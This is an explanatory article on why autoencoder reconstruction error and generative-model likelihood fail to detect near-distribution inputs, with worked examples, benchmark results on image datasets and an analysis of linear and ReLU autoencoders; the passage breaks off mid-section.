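# Why autoencoder reconstruction error fails to separate near-distribution inputs from in-distribution data

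## What is reconstruction error, and why was it expected to expose unfamiliar inputs?

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the input from that list. Some detail is usually lost, and the distance between the original and the rebuilt version is the reconstruction error. To spot unfamiliar inputs, engineers train the network only on ordinary data and take a large error on a later input as a sign that it is unlike the training data. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, credit Sakurada and Yairi with an early demonstration in 2014. The method is still in use. The survey *Deep Learning for Anomaly Detection in Railway Systems* (2026) describes it as well suited to railways, where labelled examples of faults are scarce, because it needs none.

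In-distribution data come from the same source as the training set. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source, and a detector should flag it. Some OOD inputs look nothing like the training data, but near-distribution ones share much of its structure, and reconstruction error fails most often on these.

The failure matters because a neural network returns an output for any input of the right shape. A classifier trained to recognise cars and cyclists will still assign one of its labels to an unfamiliar kind of object, sometimes with high confidence. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle's perception system. If a detector flags the unfamiliar input, the system can hand control to a person or, as Mittag and colleagues suggest for robots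 and vehicles, switch to a safe controller. If the detector misses it, the rest of the system treats the input as ordinary. False alarms can also cause needless stops or waste an operator's time, but people at least notice them.

### The score and the threshold

An autoencoder consists of an encoder f and a decoder g. The encoder turns an input x, a list of n numbers, into a code z = f(x), a list of d numbers. The decoder turns the code back into a list of n numbers, g(z). Usually d is much smaller than n, and the narrow layer that holds the code is called the bottleneck. The space of all possible codes is the latent space. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) uses the example of handwritten digit images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. The network has 784 input units, 64 units in the middle and 784 output units, so the decoder has to redraw each digit from 64 numbers.

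Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make the average squared error over the N training inputs as small as possible:

(1/N) Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − g(f(xᵢ))‖²

After training, the same quantity for a single new input becomes its anomaly score:

s(x) = ‖x − g(f(x))‖²

The detector flags x if s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Many papers report the mean squared error, s(x)/n, which ranks inputs in the same order as s(x) as long as they all have the same size.

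Choosing τ requires no unfamiliar data. The designer runs the network on familiar inputs held out from training and sets τ so that only a chosen fraction of their errors, say 5%, lies above it. *Out-of-Distribution Radar Detection with Complex VAEs* (2026) lists this among the method's advantages for radar, where engineers work to a prescribed false-alarm rate. Setting τ this way controls the false-alarm rate but not the miss rate, which depends on how well the network reconstructs unfamiliar inputs.

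The method depends on the bottleneck. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, point out that with a large enough code and flexible enough networks, the encoder and decoder together can become the identity function, which copies every input to the output. The reconstruction error would then be zero for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

### The assumption, and what training leaves open

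A small example shows why reconstruction error was expected to expose unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the familiar inputs are the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The encoder compresses each pair to its average, and the decoder outputs that average twice. This reconstructs all three familiar inputs exactly. The unfamiliar input (3, −1) has an average of 1, so the decoder returns (1, 1), and the squared error is 2² + 2² = 8. A single number is enough to encode the familiar pairs because the two numbers in each pair are equal. The new input lacks that regularity, so the same compression loses information about it.

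Images have the same kind of regularities, but many more of them. Handwritten digits consist of a few connected strokes on an empty background, and an encoder can leave whatever all digits have in common out of the code. The argument is that a network that has learned to compress only familiar data cannot rebuild anything else. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* adds a picture of a shoe, as an outlier, to 10,000 test images of digits. A code of 64 numbers that is enough to rebuild a digit should not be enough to rebuild the shoe.

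Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split this expectation into two assumptions, that the network will reconstruct new familiar inputs about as accurately as the training examples and that it will reconstruct abnormal inputs less accurately. The first is the usual hope in machine learning that a model will generalize to new examples from the same source, and anyone can check it on held-out data. The second is much harder to check, because "abnormal" covers everything the designer did not collect.

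Training also does nothing to make the second assumption true. Minimising the average above lowers the error on the training inputs, but no term in it raises the error on any others. In the example with pairs, (3, −1) scored 8 because that particular decoder can produce only pairs of equal numbers. Its learned range, the set of all outputs the trained autoencoder can produce, is a straight diagonal line. A more flexible decoder could trace a curve through (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) that then bends round to (3, −1). With a matching encoder, its error would be zero on the training inputs and on (3, −1). The training data give no reason to prefer one network over the other, so relying on the assumption means betting on how the architecture and training procedure will behave away from the data.

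People have doubted for years that unfamiliar inputs reliably produce higher reconstruction error. Denouden and colleagues reported in 2018 that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct out-of-distribution images with less error than many familiar ones. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, state that the assumption does not hold and warn that many of the fields relying on it, such as medical imaging and industrial inspection, are safety-critical. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) calls the assumption "not generally reliable".

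### The variational autoencoder

A plain autoencoder produces a reconstruction error but no probabilities. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE), which turns an autoencoder's encoder and decoder into a probability model. The model draws a code z from a fixed distribution p(z), called the prior and usually a standard Gaussian, then draws the input x from a distribution p(x|z) that the decoder computes from z. The likelihood p(x) is the probability density that the model assigns to x. Computing it requires integrating p(x|z)p(z) over every possible code, which can't be done exactly when the decoder is a neural network.

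Kingma and Welling get round this with an encoder that returns a distribution over codes, q(z|x), in place of a single code. For any such encoder,

log p(x) = ELBO(x) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x))

where p(z|x) is the true distribution over the codes that could have produced x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, so the ELBO, short for evidence lower bound, can never exceed the log-likelihood. Training maximises the ELBO, which has two parts:

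ELBO(x) = E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

E is the average over codes z drawn from q(z|x), the encoder's distribution for x. The first term is the reconstruction term, which measures how much density the decoder assigns to x given such a code. The second is a penalty that grows as q(z|x) moves away from the prior.

For real-valued data Kingma and Welling let the decoder's distribution be a Gaussian. If its centre is g(z) and its variance is a fixed number σ², then

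log p(x|z) = −‖x − g(z)‖² / (2σ²) − (n/2) log(2πσ²)

The last piece is the same for every input, which leaves the squared reconstruction error with a minus sign and a scale factor. So a VAE with a Gaussian decoder minimises the same error as a plain autoencoder, averaged over sampled codes, plus the penalty. *Balancing reconstruction error and Kullback-Leibler divergence in Variational Autoencoders* (2020) explains that the variance sets the relative weight of the two, with a small σ² giving squared error more weight. Other decoders give other reconstruction terms. For black-and-white pixels, Kingma and Welling use the log-probability of a yes-or-no outcome at each pixel.

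With a VAE, one can therefore flag an input either for a poor reconstruction term alone, which is close to the older method, or for a low ELBO, as a stand-in for low likelihood.

### Likelihood as a score

The idea of flagging low-likelihood inputs predates these networks. Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) identified novel inputs as an important source of errors in industrial neural networks and tested a novelty measure on the problem of monitoring oil flow in pipelines. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) credit Bishop with proposing to fit a density to the training inputs and refuse to predict wherever that density is low. The predicting network probably saw too few examples there to be trusted.

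In theory, scoring inputs by probability density fixes the gap in reconstruction scoring. A density must integrate to one over the input space, so training can raise it around the training data only by lowering it elsewhere. But this constrains only the total, and in high dimensions the points of highest density may lie outside the typical set, the region where nearly all samples fall.

How well low density identifies unfamiliar inputs also depends on which ones turn up. In *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) give the best possible score for telling two sources apart, which is the ratio of the input's density under the unfamiliar source to its density under the familiar one. A designer rarely knows the density under the unfamiliar source. If unfamiliar inputs were spread evenly over the whole space, that density would be constant, so ranking by the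 ratio would be equivalent to ranking by low familiar density, and Bishop's rule would be optimal. Near-distribution inputs are far from evenly spread because they cluster around the training data.

Normalizing flows and PixelCNN compute an exact likelihood, while a VAE gives only a bound. A normalizing flow uses invertible transformations to map the input to a point in a simple distribution, such as a Gaussian, and corrects the density at that point for how much the transformations stretched or squeezed the space. PixelCNN predicts the probability of each pixel value from the pixels before it and multiplies these probabilities together.

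Papers usually report likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the input. A lower number means a more likely input. *Pixel Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) interprets it as the number of bits per value that a compression scheme based on the model would need. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each of which takes 8 bits uncompressed, for a total of 24,576 bits. Nalisnick and colleagues trained a flow model called Glow on small photographs, and it averaged 3.46 bits per dimension on new photographs from the same source, or about 10,600 bits for an image of that size. Dividing by the number of values makes differences in likelihood look smaller than they are. If two such images differ by 0.1 bits per dimension, one is about 2³⁰⁷ times as likely as the other.

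Pixel values are whole numbers, so a model of continuous density could reach an arbitrarily high likelihood by concentrating density on exactly those numbers, and its likelihood would then no longer measure compression. *A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) describes how adding uniform random noise to each pixel value prevents this. The average log-likelihood on the noisy data cannot exceed that of a matching model of the original whole numbers.

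### Measuring a detector

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so comparing two scoring methods at a single threshold can mislead. The standard summary is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs flagged against the share of in-distribution inputs flagged, over all thresholds. The area equals the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one, so on a small sample it can be calculated by counting the share of pairs in which the OOD input scores higher.

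If four familiar inputs have errors 2, 3, 4 and 5, and four unfamiliar ones have errors 1, 3.5, 4.5 and 6, there are sixteen pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar input. The unfamiliar error of 1 is higher than none of the familiar errors, 3.5 is higher than two, 4.5 is higher than three, and 6 is higher than all four. The unfamiliar input has the higher error in nine of the sixteen pairs, so the AUROC is 9/16, or about 0.56. Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) gives 0.5 as the AUROC for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. Below 0.5, the unfamiliar inputs tend to score as more normal than the familiar ones.

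In this example, the unfamiliar inputs have a higher average error than the familiar ones, as expected (3.75 against 3.5), but the detector does only slightly better than chance. A threshold of 4.2 catches two of the four unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags one familiar input. Catching the unfamiliar input with error 1 would require a threshold below 1, which would also flag every familiar input.

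Reconstruction error varies widely in how well it detects OOD inputs. Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on a single handwritten digit and treated the other nine digits as OOD. The best AUROC for reconstruction error across ten bottleneck sizes was 0.999 for the network trained only on 1s, but 0.778 for the one trained only on 8s.

### The image datasets

Most experiments on this question use a few public collections of small images. Researchers train on one collection and use another in the same format as the source of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs.

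| Dataset | Format | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | Handwritten digits, 0 to 9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | Clothes, shoes and bags from the retailer Zalando |
| KMNIST | 28 × 28, greyscale | Handwritten Japanese characters in an old cursive script |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | Photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, horses and trucks |
| CIFAR-100 | 32 × 32, colour | Photographs in a hundred other, narrower classes |
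| SVHN | 32 × 32, colour | Digits from photographs of house numbers |

These datasets can be near each other in meaning or in low-level features, which are local properties of an image such as edges and strokes. MNIST and KMNIST are near in low-level features because both show pale pen marks on black, though the marks represent different things. MNIST and SVHN are near in meaning because both show digits, but they look very different. CIFAR-100 is near CIFAR-10 in both respects. For example, CIFAR-100 has photos of buses and pickup trucks, and CIFAR-10 has photos of cars and lorries.

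Squared error directly measures only nearness in pixels, which can differ from both of the other kinds of nearness. Theis and colleagues cropped a 28 × 28 window from each CIFAR-10 training image, then shifted the window diagonally, one pixel at a time. The pictures looked almost unchanged, but in one example, a two-pixel shift made a different training image the nearest match.

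## How do likelihood and reconstruction scores perform on data close to the training set?

In 2018, two research groups tested Bishop's rule of distrusting low-density inputs on then-current generative models, and the rule failed on datasets that people can easily tell apart.

### Higher likelihood for the wrong images

Nalisnick and colleagues trained one Glow model on Fashion-MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, then tested each on new images from its training source and on images of the same size from a different dataset. The Fashion-MNIST model averaged 2.958 bits per dimension on new Fashion-MNIST images and 1.833 on MNIST digits. The CIFAR-10 model averaged 3.464 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.389 on SVHN house numbers. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, so both models assigned higher likelihood, on average, to images from the dataset they weren't trained on. The gap between CIFAR-10 and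 SVHN is about 3,300 bits per image.

Histograms of the individual likelihoods show that the unfamiliar images as a whole are shifted towards higher values, so a few outliers do not explain the higher average. The same shift appeared in PixelCNN, a VAE and RealNVP (an older flow model). Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, gave SVHN a higher likelihood than faces. When trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it gave much higher likelihoods to SVHN, and modestly higher ones to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, than to ImageNet images. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. *WAIC, but Why?* (Choi, Jang and Alemi, 2018) reported the same reversal at about the same time, for SVHN under models of CIFAR-10 and for MNIST under models of Fashion-MNIST.

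The effect does not hold in the other direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, CIFAR-10 images did not get higher likelihood than SVHN images. The SVHN model averaged 2.057 bits per dimension on new house numbers, about a third of a bit less than the CIFAR-10 model. Training on CIFAR-10 instead of SVHN therefore adds roughly 1,000 bits per SVHN image. A detector with only the CIFAR-10 model can't measure this increase, because it can only compare SVHN images with CIFAR-10 images, which take far more bits to encode. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute that difference partly to the variances of the two datasets.

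Some density models avoid this reversal. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) tested masked autoregressive flows, which use fully connected layers where Glow and PixelCNN use convolutions. When trained on CIFAR-10, both these flows and a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the raw pixels separated it perfectly from SVHN, with an AUROC of 1.0. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the Gaussian reached 0.865, a flow with 1.1 million parameters reached 0.918, and a flow with 34.6 million reached only 0.735. The larger flow was worse at detection even though it fit Fashion-MNIST better, giving the test images a much higher likelihood than the smaller flow did.

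### The same test on variational autoencoders

VAEs are the most relevant models here because they are also autoencoders. *Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) repeated the two main comparisons with VAEs and proposed a replacement score, likelihood regret. The decoder outputs a probability for each of a pixel's 256 possible brightness levels, so the reconstruction term is a log-probability rather than a squared error. The latent code has 100 dimensions.

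On 1,000 random test images from each dataset, likelihood had an AUROC of 0.165 for MNIST under the Fashion-MNIST model and 0.161 for SVHN under the CIFAR-10 model. The Fashion-MNIST model assigned a random digit a higher likelihood than a random piece of clothing in about five pairs out of six. On samples of 5,000 images, the AUROCs were 0.201 and 0.193. A threshold that caught 80% of the SVHN images would also have flagged 97% of the CIFAR-10 images.

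The VAEs also reconstructed the unfamiliar images well. In the examples Xiao and colleagues show, the model trained on clothing reproduces handwritten digits clearly, and the CIFAR-10 model does well on images from several datasets. This is a judgement by eye, since they give no separate detection figures for reconstruction error, but it goes against the earlier expectation that a network trained on clothes would reconstruct handwritten digits poorly.

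Xiao and colleagues tested whether the bottleneck was too wide or the penalty on the code too weak, but no setting they tried brought the AUROC for MNIST or SVHN close to 0.5. When they varied the number of channels in the convolutional layers from a quarter to four times the original, the AUROC stayed between 0.110 and 0.237 for MNIST and between 0.176 and 0.203 for SVHN. Varying the weight of the penalty from a tenth to ten times its usual value made just as little difference.

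The VAE's average likelihoods for different datasets were closer together than those of Glow and PixelCNN. CIFAR-10 and SVHN were 0.49 bits per dimension apart in the VAE, 1.40 in Glow and 1.18 in PixelCNN. The gap between CIFAR-10 and random noise was 1.86 bits per dimension in the VAE and more than 5 in the other two. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck makes a VAE ignore some of the information in an image, while flows and PixelCNN model every pixel. The models differed much less when trained on Fashion-MNIST, where the gap to MNIST was 1.02 bits per dimension in the VAE, 1.15 in Glow and 1.17 in PixelCNN. A narrow gap matters mainly for methods that try to correct the likelihood, because a correction of fixed size can outweigh it.

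Flagging high likelihoods instead of low ones would turn the AUROC of 0.16 for house numbers into 0.84, but it would also pass every random noise image as normal, because the CIFAR-10 VAE had an AUROC of 1 on noise. Flagging both extremes would deal with noise and house numbers together. It would do little for LSUN, a collection of photographs of scenes and rooms, or for the faces in CelebA. Their AUROCs under the same model were 0.494 and 0.465, so their likelihoods mostly fell among those of CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues point out that these images have textures similar to CIFAR-10's.

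So likelihood can fail in two ways. SVHN and MNIST images score systematically too well, so their scores could help detect them, but only if we knew in advance that unfamiliar data would score better. The scores of LSUN and CelebA images overlap with those of in-distribution images, so they barely help tell the two apart.

### Three senses of "near"

In both well-known dataset pairs, Fashion-MNIST with MNIST and CIFAR-10 with SVHN, the two datasets are not close in meaning. A trouser leg and a handwritten 1, for example, are unrelated things, but both appear as a pale, upright shape in the middle of a black square. *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits* (2025) describes Fashion-MNIST as having pixel statistics similar to MNIST's.

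The pairs are easier to tell apart by their pixels than by their likelihoods. Just and Ghosal showed that a flat boundary in the 784-dimensional space of pixel values separates Fashion-MNIST from MNIST without error. A flat boundary misclassified 18% of CIFAR-10 and 15% of SVHN, but a neural network with three hidden units, working from a 30-number summary of each image, correctly classified 99.1% of SVHN and 95.6% of CIFAR-10. The pixels therefore contain the information needed to tell the datasets apart, and it is easy to extract with examples of both, but a detector has examples of only one.

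The table shows roughly how near each pair is in each sense of nearness. The pixel column means little for photographs, as the shifted CIFAR-10 crops showed.

| Pair | In pixels | In low-level features | In meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST and MNIST | Separable | Partly shared | Far |
| CIFAR-10 and SVHN | Mostly separable | Partly shared | Far |
| KMNIST and MNIST | Mixed | Near | Fairly far |
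| One digit and the other nine | Near for some digits | Near | Near |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Mixed | Near | Near |
| A photograph and a blurred copy | Near | Fine detail differs | Same |

Likelihood doesn't get steadily worse further down the table. Xiao and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST model had an AUROC of 0.731 on KMNIST, which is poor but far better than its 0.201 on MNIST, even though both datasets consist of pen strokes. Choi and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST and tested it on mirrored digits, which have the same strokes in a different arrangement. Likelihood had an AUROC of 0.841 for digits flipped left to right and 0.800 for those flipped upside down, compared with 1 for Fashion-MNIST. A flipped 0 or 8 is still an ordinary digit, so no detector could have reached 1 on the mirrored digits.

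The codes may separate the datasets less reliably than the full likelihood. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, an MNIST-trained VAE gave familiar and unfamiliar images codes with such similar densities that detection was almost impossible. Yet in Choi and colleagues' VAE, the penalty on the code alone separated Fashion-MNIST from MNIST perfectly, though it scored only 0.600 on digits flipped left to right. Two VAEs trained on the same dataset can evidently differ a lot in how well their codes separate familiar from unfamiliar images.

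### Reconstruction error on near pairs

A VAE's likelihood combines reconstruction error with the penalty on the code, so the figures above don't measure reconstruction error alone. Feng, Ng and Easwaran (2021) measured it separately in a side experiment in their paper on driving safety, *Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications*. They trained two VAEs of the same design, one on KMNIST and one on MNIST, each with a code of 32 numbers, and used mean squared error as the score.

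When the network was trained on the Japanese characters, its reconstruction errors on digits overlapped its errors on the characters, but when it was trained on the digits, its errors on the characters were clearly larger than on the digits. Feng and colleagues saw a weaker form of the same pattern with CIFAR-10 and SVHN. They show the overlap in histograms and give no AUROC, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction matches what Nalisnick and colleagues had found for likelihood.

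Distance alone can't explain this asymmetry, because by any ordinary measure the distance between MNIST and KMNIST is the same in both directions. If only distance mattered, both networks would have done equally well. The result must also depend on which dataset the network learned to reconstruct.

The digit 1 shows a similar asymmetry within MNIST. Denouden and colleagues' near-perfect result suggests that it is an easy digit to train on. *Anomaly Detection Based on Multiple-Hypothesis Autoencoder* (2021) trained an autoencoder on 1s alone, repeated the experiment 30 times and found that the other digits had higher errors than the 1s, with the 7s coming closest. But reconstruction error does badly when 1 is the anomaly. *Clustering and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection with L2 Normalized Deep Auto-Encoder Representations* (2018) treated each digit in turn as the anomaly and left a tenth of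 its images in the training set. Detection was very poor for 1, 7 and 9, and poorest for 1.

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* gives the most recent figures. It trained networks on the digits 4, 5 and 7 and counted how often the image error exceeded a threshold that only a few per cent of familiar digits exceeded:

| Unfamiliar digit | Share flagged by image error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 96.5% |
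| 0 | 95.2% |
| 8 | 87.6% |
| 3 | 82.7% |
| 6 | 58.1% |
| 1 | 12.3% |
| 9 | 10.1% |

These networks had extra training meant to stop them from reconstructing unfamiliar inputs, but they still failed to flag about nine in ten of the 1s and 9s.

*Exploring Deep Anomaly Detection Methods Based on Capsule Net* (2019) tested a capsule network, a type of classifier that also rebuilds its input, on digits held out of training. With 2 held out, reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.970. The network rebuilt the 2s as a jumble of 1s, 3s, 6s and 7s, none of which fits a 2 well. With 9 held out, the AUROC of reconstruction error was 0.12 lower than that of a score based on the network's class probabilities. The network rebuilt most of the 9s as 4s, which overlap 9s along most of their strokes, so the squared error was small. An unfamiliar image can therefore have a low reconstruction error even when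 the network fails to rebuild it, provided that some familiar image has similar pixel values.

### Photographs and their blurred copies

Reconstruction error is much worse at detecting unfamiliar classes in photographs than in digits. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* trained plain autoencoders on one class at a time and used the remaining classes as unfamiliar inputs. The average AUROC was 0.947 for MNIST and 0.916 for Fashion-MNIST, but 0.690 for CIFAR-10 and 0.654 for the twenty broad groups of CIFAR-100. A network that can rebuild one class of photographs has learned to rebuild edges, shading and patches of colour, which also make up the other classes.

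The paper also tested damaged photographs, which are closer to what a vehicle's camera might record. The plain autoencoder and the VAE were trained on 8,693 clean photographs and then used to detect blurred, rainy, noisy or underwater images. Both detected added noise almost perfectly. For blur, the average AUROC over seven test settings was 0.568 for the autoencoder and 0.133 for the VAE. Over all sixteen settings, the averages were 0.504 and 0.452, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

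These similar averages come from two different faults. With the VAE, reconstruction quality itself is reversed. The model discards fine detail, so it rebuilds a blurred photograph, which has little fine detail to lose, much better than a clean one. The paper measures this by peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic scale on which a 10-decibel increase means a tenfold drop in squared error. The ratio rose from 27.59 decibels on clean images to 37.01 on images of the same scenes under the strongest blur, so the squared error was almost nine times smaller on the blurred images.

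The plain autoencoder reconstructed clean and blurred images almost equally well, with a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 63.04 decibels on clean images and 62.72 under the same blur. For 8-bit images, 63 decibels corresponds to a typical error of less than a fifth of one brightness level per pixel. The network had come close to the identity function that Duarte and colleagues warn about, and an error that small gives almost no information about where an image came from.

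The autoencoder reconstructs its inputs far better than the VAE does, but one of them is close to useless at detecting blur and the other is worse than guessing.

### A benchmark built for near inputs

*Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzaei, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) measures how much worse detectors perform when unfamiliar inputs are close in meaning to the training data. In the usual test, a detector learns one class of CIFAR-10 and must flag the other nine. In the paper's test, it must flag the nearest class from CIFAR-100, so a detector trained on cats would face tigers or lions instead of cars and ships.

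PANDA, which adapts features from a network already trained on a large image collection, had an AUROC of 0.962 on the usual test and 0.768 on the near-distribution test, a drop of about 20%. The AUROC of MSAD, a related method, fell from 0.972 to 0.795. Unadapted features from one large pretrained network fell further, from 0.925 to 0.585. PANDA's AUROC fell by almost 0.4 on another test, where the unfamiliar inputs were images of the training class generated by a diffusion model whose training was stopped early. These images resemble the class but contain small errors.

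The tests also included collections whose classes naturally differ only in detail, such as aircraft models and types of white blood cell. CSI, a detector that learns its features from scratch, had an AUROC of 0.943 on the usual CIFAR-10 test but 0.504 on the blood cells. PANDA scored 0.874 on the same cells, so detectors can sometimes pick up fine-grained differences.

This benchmark provides limited evidence about autoencoders because most of its detectors compare learned features and never reconstruct anything. Their drops in performance show that near inputs are hard for detectors in general, not only for those that use reconstruction. Mirzae and colleagues also describe the nearest class as the one with the lowest AUROC in anomaly detection. If classes count as near because they are hard to detect, some of the drop follows from the selection. The blood cells and aircraft don't have this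 problem because the datasets' makers fixed those classes beforehand.

### What tests of this kind leave out

Almost every figure above comes from taking a labelled dataset and calling some of its classes normal and the rest anomalous. Researchers do this because, as Bouman and Heskes point out, image datasets with true anomalies are very rare. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) warns that the resulting "anomalies" are too uniform to represent real ones well. Each is a clean, well-centred picture, unlike what a scratched lens or failing sensor produces. A detector could do well on held-out digits without ever having been tested on simple noise.

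How the classes are split also matters. *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019) argues against training on one class and treating all the others as anomalies, the setup that produced the CIFAR-10 figures above. In practice, someone who models a single kind of object usually wants to detect subtle variations of it, such as a faulty part among good ones, rather than tell horses from aeroplanes. The paper recommends training on all classes but one and testing on the one left out.

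A high score on a class split also doesn't necessarily mean that a detector has learned to recognize the class. *Comparison of Anomaly Detectors* (2020) built a detector for CIFAR-10's aeroplane class that only counts blue pixels and rates images with more of them as more normal, whether or not they show an aeroplane. Its AUROC was 0.68, close to the 0.700 that *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* lists for a VAE on the same class.

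Results on MNIST depend heavily on which digits count as normal. In *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, the same plain autoencoder, with a code of nine numbers, gave these results over five random seeds, the numbers that fix the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training:

| Normal digits | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9 | 0.704 | 0.016 |
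| 2, 3, 6, 9 | 0.829 | 0.009 |
| 4, 5, 7 | 0.893 | 0.008 |
| 1, 2, 5, 7, 8 | 0.910 | 0.008 |

The best result comes from the only set in which 1 is a normal digit. The worst comes from a set in which 1 is one of only three anomalous digits, so it weighs heavily in the average. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.30 on 1s and 0.95 on every other anomalous digit, with equal numbers of each. The same detector's overall AUROC would be 0.73 with three anomalous digits and 0.86 with seven. An AUROC from one choice of digits is therefore a weak basis for comparing methods from different papers.

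The seed affects these averages far less than the choice of digits does, but it can matter a great deal for a single digit. The networks trained on 4, 5 and 7 flagged an average of 12.3% of 1s over twelve runs, with a standard deviation of 9.4 percentage points, so some runs must have flagged a fair number of 1s and others almost none.

The figures for single classes, from 0.947 on MNIST down to 0.654 on CIFAR-100, are also somewhat inflated. During training, the researchers tested each network every 20 steps on a validation set of both normal and anomalous images and kept the version that did best, which an engineer with no examples of unfamiliar inputs could not do.

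## How can an autoencoder reconstruct inputs it was never trained on?

An autoencoder reconstructs an input without error if the decoder can produce that input and the encoder picks the code that produces it. *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021) and *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) call this outlier reconstruction when it happens outside the training data. For the simplest autoencoders, a few lines of algebra show where it happens.

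### Linear autoencoders

Principal component analysis (PCA), the classical way to compress data, finds the d perpendicular directions along which the training data vary most and encodes an input as its d coordinates along them. Let V be the matrix whose columns are these directions, each of length one. If x is an input written as a row of n numbers, with the training mean subtracted, its code is xV and its reconstruction is xVVᵀ.

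Because the columns of V are perpendicular and have length one, VᵀV is the identity matrix. Now take any point a in the flat subspace that the d directions span. It has the form a = cVᵀ for some list c of d numbers, so its reconstruction is

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

and its error is zero. Nothing in this proof limits the size of c. The training set is finite, so all of it lies within some distance R of the mean. If c is longer than R + δ, then a is more than δ away from every training point, and δ can be as large as we like.

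A linear autoencoder, which has no activation functions, has the same weakness. Bouman and Heskes build on Bourlard and Kamp (1988) and Baldi and Hornik (1989), who connected these networks to PCA. At the lowest possible squared error, the encoder's weights equal VC for some invertible matrix C, and the decoder's weights equal C⁻¹Vᵀ. C and C⁻¹ cancel, leaving VVᵀ again. Adding more linear layers doesn't change this, because their matrices multiply into one. Bias terms only subtract the training mean and add it back.

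The earlier network that compressed the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) to their averages is of this kind. The point (10, 10) has an average of 10, so the network rebuilds it with an error of 0, although the nearest training point is 9.9 away. The point (0.5, −0.5) has an average of 0, so the network returns (0, 0), with a squared error of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. It is only 1.6 away from (1, 1), yet it gets a higher anomaly score than (10, 10).

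The squared distance between an input and a training point on the line is, by Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of a squared distance along the line and a squared distance at right angles to it. Reconstruction error measures only the part at right angles. The code still gives the position along the line, so the input (10, 10) has the code 10, while the training codes run from 1 to 3.

Denouden and colleagues suspected in 2018 that nonlinear autoencoders fail in the same way. They trained an autoencoder with a 16-number code on images of 0s, and it reconstructed some images of other digits with less error than at least 48% of the test 0s. They thought such images lie close to the learned range but have codes far from those of the training images.

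There is a limit to how far an image can be from the training data, since pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, but the distance can still be large. If pixels run from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between two images of 28 × 28 pixels can be as high as 28.

### Beyond the data and between clusters

Most modern autoencoders use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, a ReLU network acts as a linear map plus a constant. Bouman and Heskes suggest that this happens at the edge of the data, because only a few units are active there and none of them switches further out.

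Suppose we follow a straight line away from the data. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so beyond some point the line stays within one of them. After that, each step v along the line moves the reconstruction by a fixed step u. The error stays constant if u equals v and grows slowly if u differs slightly from v, so the network still reconstructs a long stretch of the line with no training data quite well.

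Replacing the code in the pairs example with max(0, average) gives a small ReLU autoencoder. It still reconstructs (10, 10) perfectly, but (−10, −10) now gets the code 0 and comes back as (0, 0), with a squared error of 200. Reconstruction error can therefore detect such inputs on one side of the data, but it still misses them on the other.

Bouman and Heskes tested this on artificial data with two input values, so they could map the error over the whole plane. The training data were a single cluster, two clusters or a noisy parabola, with 100 points per cluster or parabola. Most of the networks compressed each input to a single number, with a hidden layer of five units before and after that number. They counted reconstruction as near-perfect wherever the mean squared error was below 0.1.

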